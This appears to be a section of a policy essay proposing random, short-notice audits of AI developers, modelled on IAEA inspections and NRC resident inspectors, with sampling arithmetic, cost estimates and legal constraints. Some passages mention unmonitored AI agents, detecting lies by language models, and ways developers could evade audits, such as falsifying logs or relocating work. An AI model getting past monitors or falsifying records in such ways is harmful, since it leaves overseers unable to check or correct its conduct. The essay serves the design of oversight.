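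The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. Its standard agreements also let it carry out some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling.

At factories that make reactor fuel, the agency uses "short notice random inspections". IAEA guidance from 2017 describes how they work for uranium arriving at a plant:

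1. The operator declares each delivery, normally on the day it arrives.
2. It sets the material aside for an agreed minimum time before using it.
3. Inspectors come at short notice on a random date.
4. Only on arrival do they tell the operator which items they will check.
5. They count, weigh and measure those items and compare the results with the declaration.

An operator who wants to lie must do so before knowing whether an inspector will check, and cannot use up the evidence before an inspector has had a chance to see it. The method also counters "borrowing", in which two plants pass the same fuel between them so that inspectors count it twice. An AI developer could similarly lend its most careful reviewers to whichever team was under inspection.

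In a version for AI, the developer could send the evaluators a digital fingerprint of the day's agent logs, alerts and permission changes each night, and keep the originals for 90 days. The fingerprint, a short code calculated from the files, would not reveal their contents but would no longer match if anyone altered them. On random days, the evaluators would name the records they want and check them against the fingerprints. This would be cheap, and the logs would stay on the developer's premises.

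Fingerprints cannot show that the logs were complete or true to begin with, and nuclear inspectors have had the same difficulty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. After Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system. Baker found no known major failures of the strongest version, but also few known attempts to cheat it.

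The unmonitored agents that METR found at Anthropic resemble an undeclared site. To find such agents, evaluators would need information beyond the developer's list of monitored agents, such as the total computing power that the company's agents use. If the listed agents accounted for only 90% of that total, the evaluators would know to look for agents missing from the list.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

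The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began a trial of resident inspectors at power plants in 1974. An NRC regulation requires the plant to give them office space, with 250 square feet as a guide, and "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to regular employees' access. Inspectors must still identify themselves and follow the plant's access rules. The regulation also forbids plant staff to announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to, which bars the kind of warning that spread between restaurants in Las Vegas.

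Several rules are meant to keep inspectors from becoming too friendly with the plant. According to the NRC (2022), they can stay at one plant for no more than seven years, must disclose existing relationships with its staff, and should avoid social activities that involve plant employees. They also inspect other sites to stay objective, and they report their findings every quarter (NRC, *Resident Inspector* page). When resident inspectors are away, NRC policy allows no more than 10 consecutive normal workdays without cover.

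The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* says that resident inspectors have "directly contributed to plant safety". This is the agency's view of its own programme, and every operating plant has residents, so there are no plants without them for comparison. The programme shows that permanent inspection of a dangerous and secretive industry is workable, but it provides no estimate of how much inspection deters unsafe practice.

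In March 2026 the NRC also voted for a leaner inspection system, citing 25 years of safe operation. Together with related changes, this cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The plan still assumes at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

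Rewarding a good record makes some sense for reactors, which change slowly, but an AI developer's record from two years ago would mostly concern models it no longer uses.

### How many records to check

Suppose a developer has 5,000 records of staff gaining access to model weights, and 100 of the records (2%) lack the required second approval. A random sample of 150 records would contain three faulty ones on average, and would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one.

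The IAEA uses a formula to choose the size of its samples:

*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

Here *N* is the number of records, *D* is the number of faulty ones, and *β* is the chance the inspector accepts of missing all the faulty ones. With 5,000 records, 100 faulty records and a *β* of 5%, *n* is 148. The next table applies the formula to other cases.

| Faulty records among 5,000 | Sample for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 95% chance |
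|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| 100 | 35 | 114 | 148 |
| 10 | 335 | 1,029 | 1,295 |
| 1 | 2,500 | 4,500 | 4,750 |

Random sampling therefore exposes repeated bad practices well but is likely to miss a single disastrous violation. If an engineer copied the weights without permission once, the evaluators would have to read nearly all the records to be confident of finding it. They would do better to search for unusually large downloads.

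The figures also hold only if the evaluators recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only 60%, a sample of 150 has an 84% chance of exposing the problem, and they would need about 246 records to get back to 95%.

For the arithmetic to hold, the developer must not control any of the following:

- **The list.** If it leaves out 90 of the 100 faulty records, the chance of finding a fault falls from 95% to 27%.
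- **The draw.** The evaluators should generate the random numbers themselves, or do so with the developer watching.
- **The records after the draw.** Staff who have a day to find the 150 records also have a day to add missing approvals.
- **The verdict.** A developer that decides what counts as a fault can explain away whatever the evaluators find.

The evaluators also have to sample individual records rather than whole weeks. Suppose the records cover 50 weeks, with 100 in each, and all the faults occurred in one week. If the evaluators read all 200 records from two randomly chosen weeks, they would have only a 4% chance of finding any faults. If they instead drew 150 records at random from the whole year, they would have a 95% chance.

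Evaluators cannot tell from one faulty record whether a careless employee or company policy caused it. IAEA inspectors who find a defect can draw a follow-up sample, and AI evaluators could do the same before recommending a penalty.

### What it would cost

If each record takes half an hour to check, a sample of 150 takes 75 hours, or about two weeks of one person's time. A permanent team would cost much more. *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation of how its proposed rules might work, places 10 to 12 federal examiners inside a developer. The budget below assumes a team of that size. The price of the AI tools comes from the investigation at OpenAI, and the other figures are guesses.

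| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Resident evaluators | 11 people at $400,000 each, including overheads | $4.4 million |
| AI tools for searching records | 12 large searches at $400,000 each | $4.8 million |
| Developer's staff who help them | 5 people at $1 million each | $5 million |
| Total | | $14.2 million |

This programme would cost Anthropic about 0.02% of revenue at its third-quarter rate of sales. It would cost a company just above the Illinois threshold of $500 million almost 3%. Smaller developers would need a smaller team or a shared one.

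Interrupting training could cost more than paying the evaluators. If a developer spends $3 billion a year on computers for training, leaving them idle for two days wastes about $16 million. Evaluators can mostly avoid this by testing saved copies of a model while training continues, as Charnock and colleagues suggest. They would need to stop a run only if they found something serious enough to justify the expense.

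### Finding enough auditors and keeping them independent

Qualified auditors may be harder to find than money. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing systems in other industries and estimates that a jurisdiction as large as the US or EU might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, though the paper describes this figure as a rough first estimate.

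With around 275 nuclear inspectors in 2018, the IAEA made more than 3,000 inspections and other checks in the field, or about 11 per inspector. In 2024 it again made over 3,000, at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Placing 11 resident inspectors at each of 12 AI developers would take 132 people, roughly half as many as the IAEA had in 2018.

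The best proposal for easing the shortage is to divide the work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that ordinary IT and security auditors already have most of the skills needed to check access controls, logs and incident response. Scarce AI specialists could then concentrate on the models.

Much of the random sampling described above is ordinary work of this kind. But a general auditor can confirm that a monitor is running and still miss the kind of gap that METR found at Anthropic.

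Even a well-staffed audit deters little if the auditor wants to please the developer. Stein and colleagues expect auditors chosen by the company they audit to be lenient in the hope of being chosen again, and the evidence from Gujarat fits this expectation. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, while private firms carry out governance and security audits under public supervision.

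In the scenario from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the developer can neither choose nor refuse its federal examiners. Each quarter the company reports how much of its research it has automated, and the examiners file their own estimate, so a large gap between the two would prompt questions. But public bodies are slower than private firms to hire and adapt, and a government can cut their budgets.

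Publicly employed inspectors can also become friends with the staff they audit. Chiodo expects embedded auditors to join the staff for Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

The NRC's limit on time at one plant is a sensible answer, and Charnock and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before evaluators can take jobs at a developer they have assessed or at its competitors. But with so few specialists, each rotation removes someone who has spent months learning the company's systems, and the waiting period makes recruitment harder. Having colleagues outside the company review the residents' findings would preserve more of that knowledge, though these reviewers would depend partly on what the residents told them.

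### Protecting secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors see. If stolen, a description of a company's security could help an attacker, and a description of its training methods would help a competitor. Nuclear inspections use "managed access", in which the IAEA and a country agree on how to protect sensitive information while still letting inspectors reach a credible conclusion. At some uranium enrichment plants, inspectors can enter the most sensitive area at short notice, but only for agreed activities such as visual checks, radiation measurements and sampling.

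An AI developer could likewise let evaluators read any record on its own computers but copy none of them. This protects information well, but the developer can abuse it by requiring an escort and a lawyer's approval for every request, which would give it advance notice of a check meant to be a surprise. Evaluators should therefore agree on the safeguards in advance and record any delay as a finding.

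Auditors also need freedom to choose their questions. The investigation at OpenAI covered only seven questions agreed beforehand, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

Goyal and colleagues tested whether auditors could make up for limited access to a model's internal workings by asking more questions or using more computing power. Extra questions and computing power mattered more than internal access when measuring whether small models treated two groups differently, but internal access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had substituted a false answer for the model's real one. For spotting lies by four larger language models, seeing one internal layer gave most of the benefit.

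A developer that wants to protect its model could therefore sometimes offer more data instead. But offering more data worked worst for catching a developer manipulating the audit, which is when deterrence matters most. The manipulation experiments also used small models the researchers trained themselves, so the results may not carry over to frontier models.

### The right to enter

NRC inspectors can enter a nuclear plant because the law makes their access a condition of operating it. IAEA inspectors enter under treaties, and each country must accept the individual inspectors in advance. US law requires no licence to train an AI model, so evaluators currently get access by contract, which a developer could let lapse after a bad report. Charnock and colleagues write that voluntary assessments expose participating companies to legal and reputational risks that other companies avoid by refusing.

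A law could require developers to admit inspectors without notice, but in the US it would have to respect the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. A court can issue that warrant without suspicion of a particular violation if the business was chosen under a general inspection plan based on neutral criteria. Choosing inspections by random draw could help an AI regulator meet that standard.

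The weakness of unannounced inspections is that a developer could turn inspectors away and use the time they spent going to court to prepare. Courts allow inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, but it is unclear whether AI development would count as one. Nightly fingerprints would reduce the damage, since the developer could not rewrite old logs unnoticed, but it could still change settings and coach staff.

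### Developers in other countries

A developer may argue that audits would help foreign rivals that aren't audited. The audits themselves would cost a leading developer little, but the safety measures they enforce could be expensive or delay a release. If a developer expects a less careful rival to overtake it, the government may be reluctant to enforce the rules, and the developer may count on that.

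The most ambitious form of unpredictable audit would be inspections under an international agreement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes visits to data centres and AI developers, including "challenge inspections" at short notice when one country suspects another of breaking the rules. The treaty banning chemical weapons provides for such inspections. For AI, inspectors could count chips, read usage logs, review code and interview staff. Satellite images and data on electricity use could help them find undeclared data centres.

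Baker thinks such a system could be no harder to accept than nuclear inspections if countries prepare for it. They would first need an affordable and secure way to check how chips are used without exposing private data. Baker also recommends starting with a limited system, because all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. A domestic programme of random checks could give inspectors practice.

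But a government has to agree to the inspections, and Wasil and colleagues describe ways to evade them, such as falsifying logs or moving the work to an organisation that has not registered as an AI developer. Large data centres and training runs are also easier to verify than careful work. Inspectors could confirm that a foreign company had stayed within the agreed limit on computing power and still not know whether anyone there was reading the alerts from its monitors.
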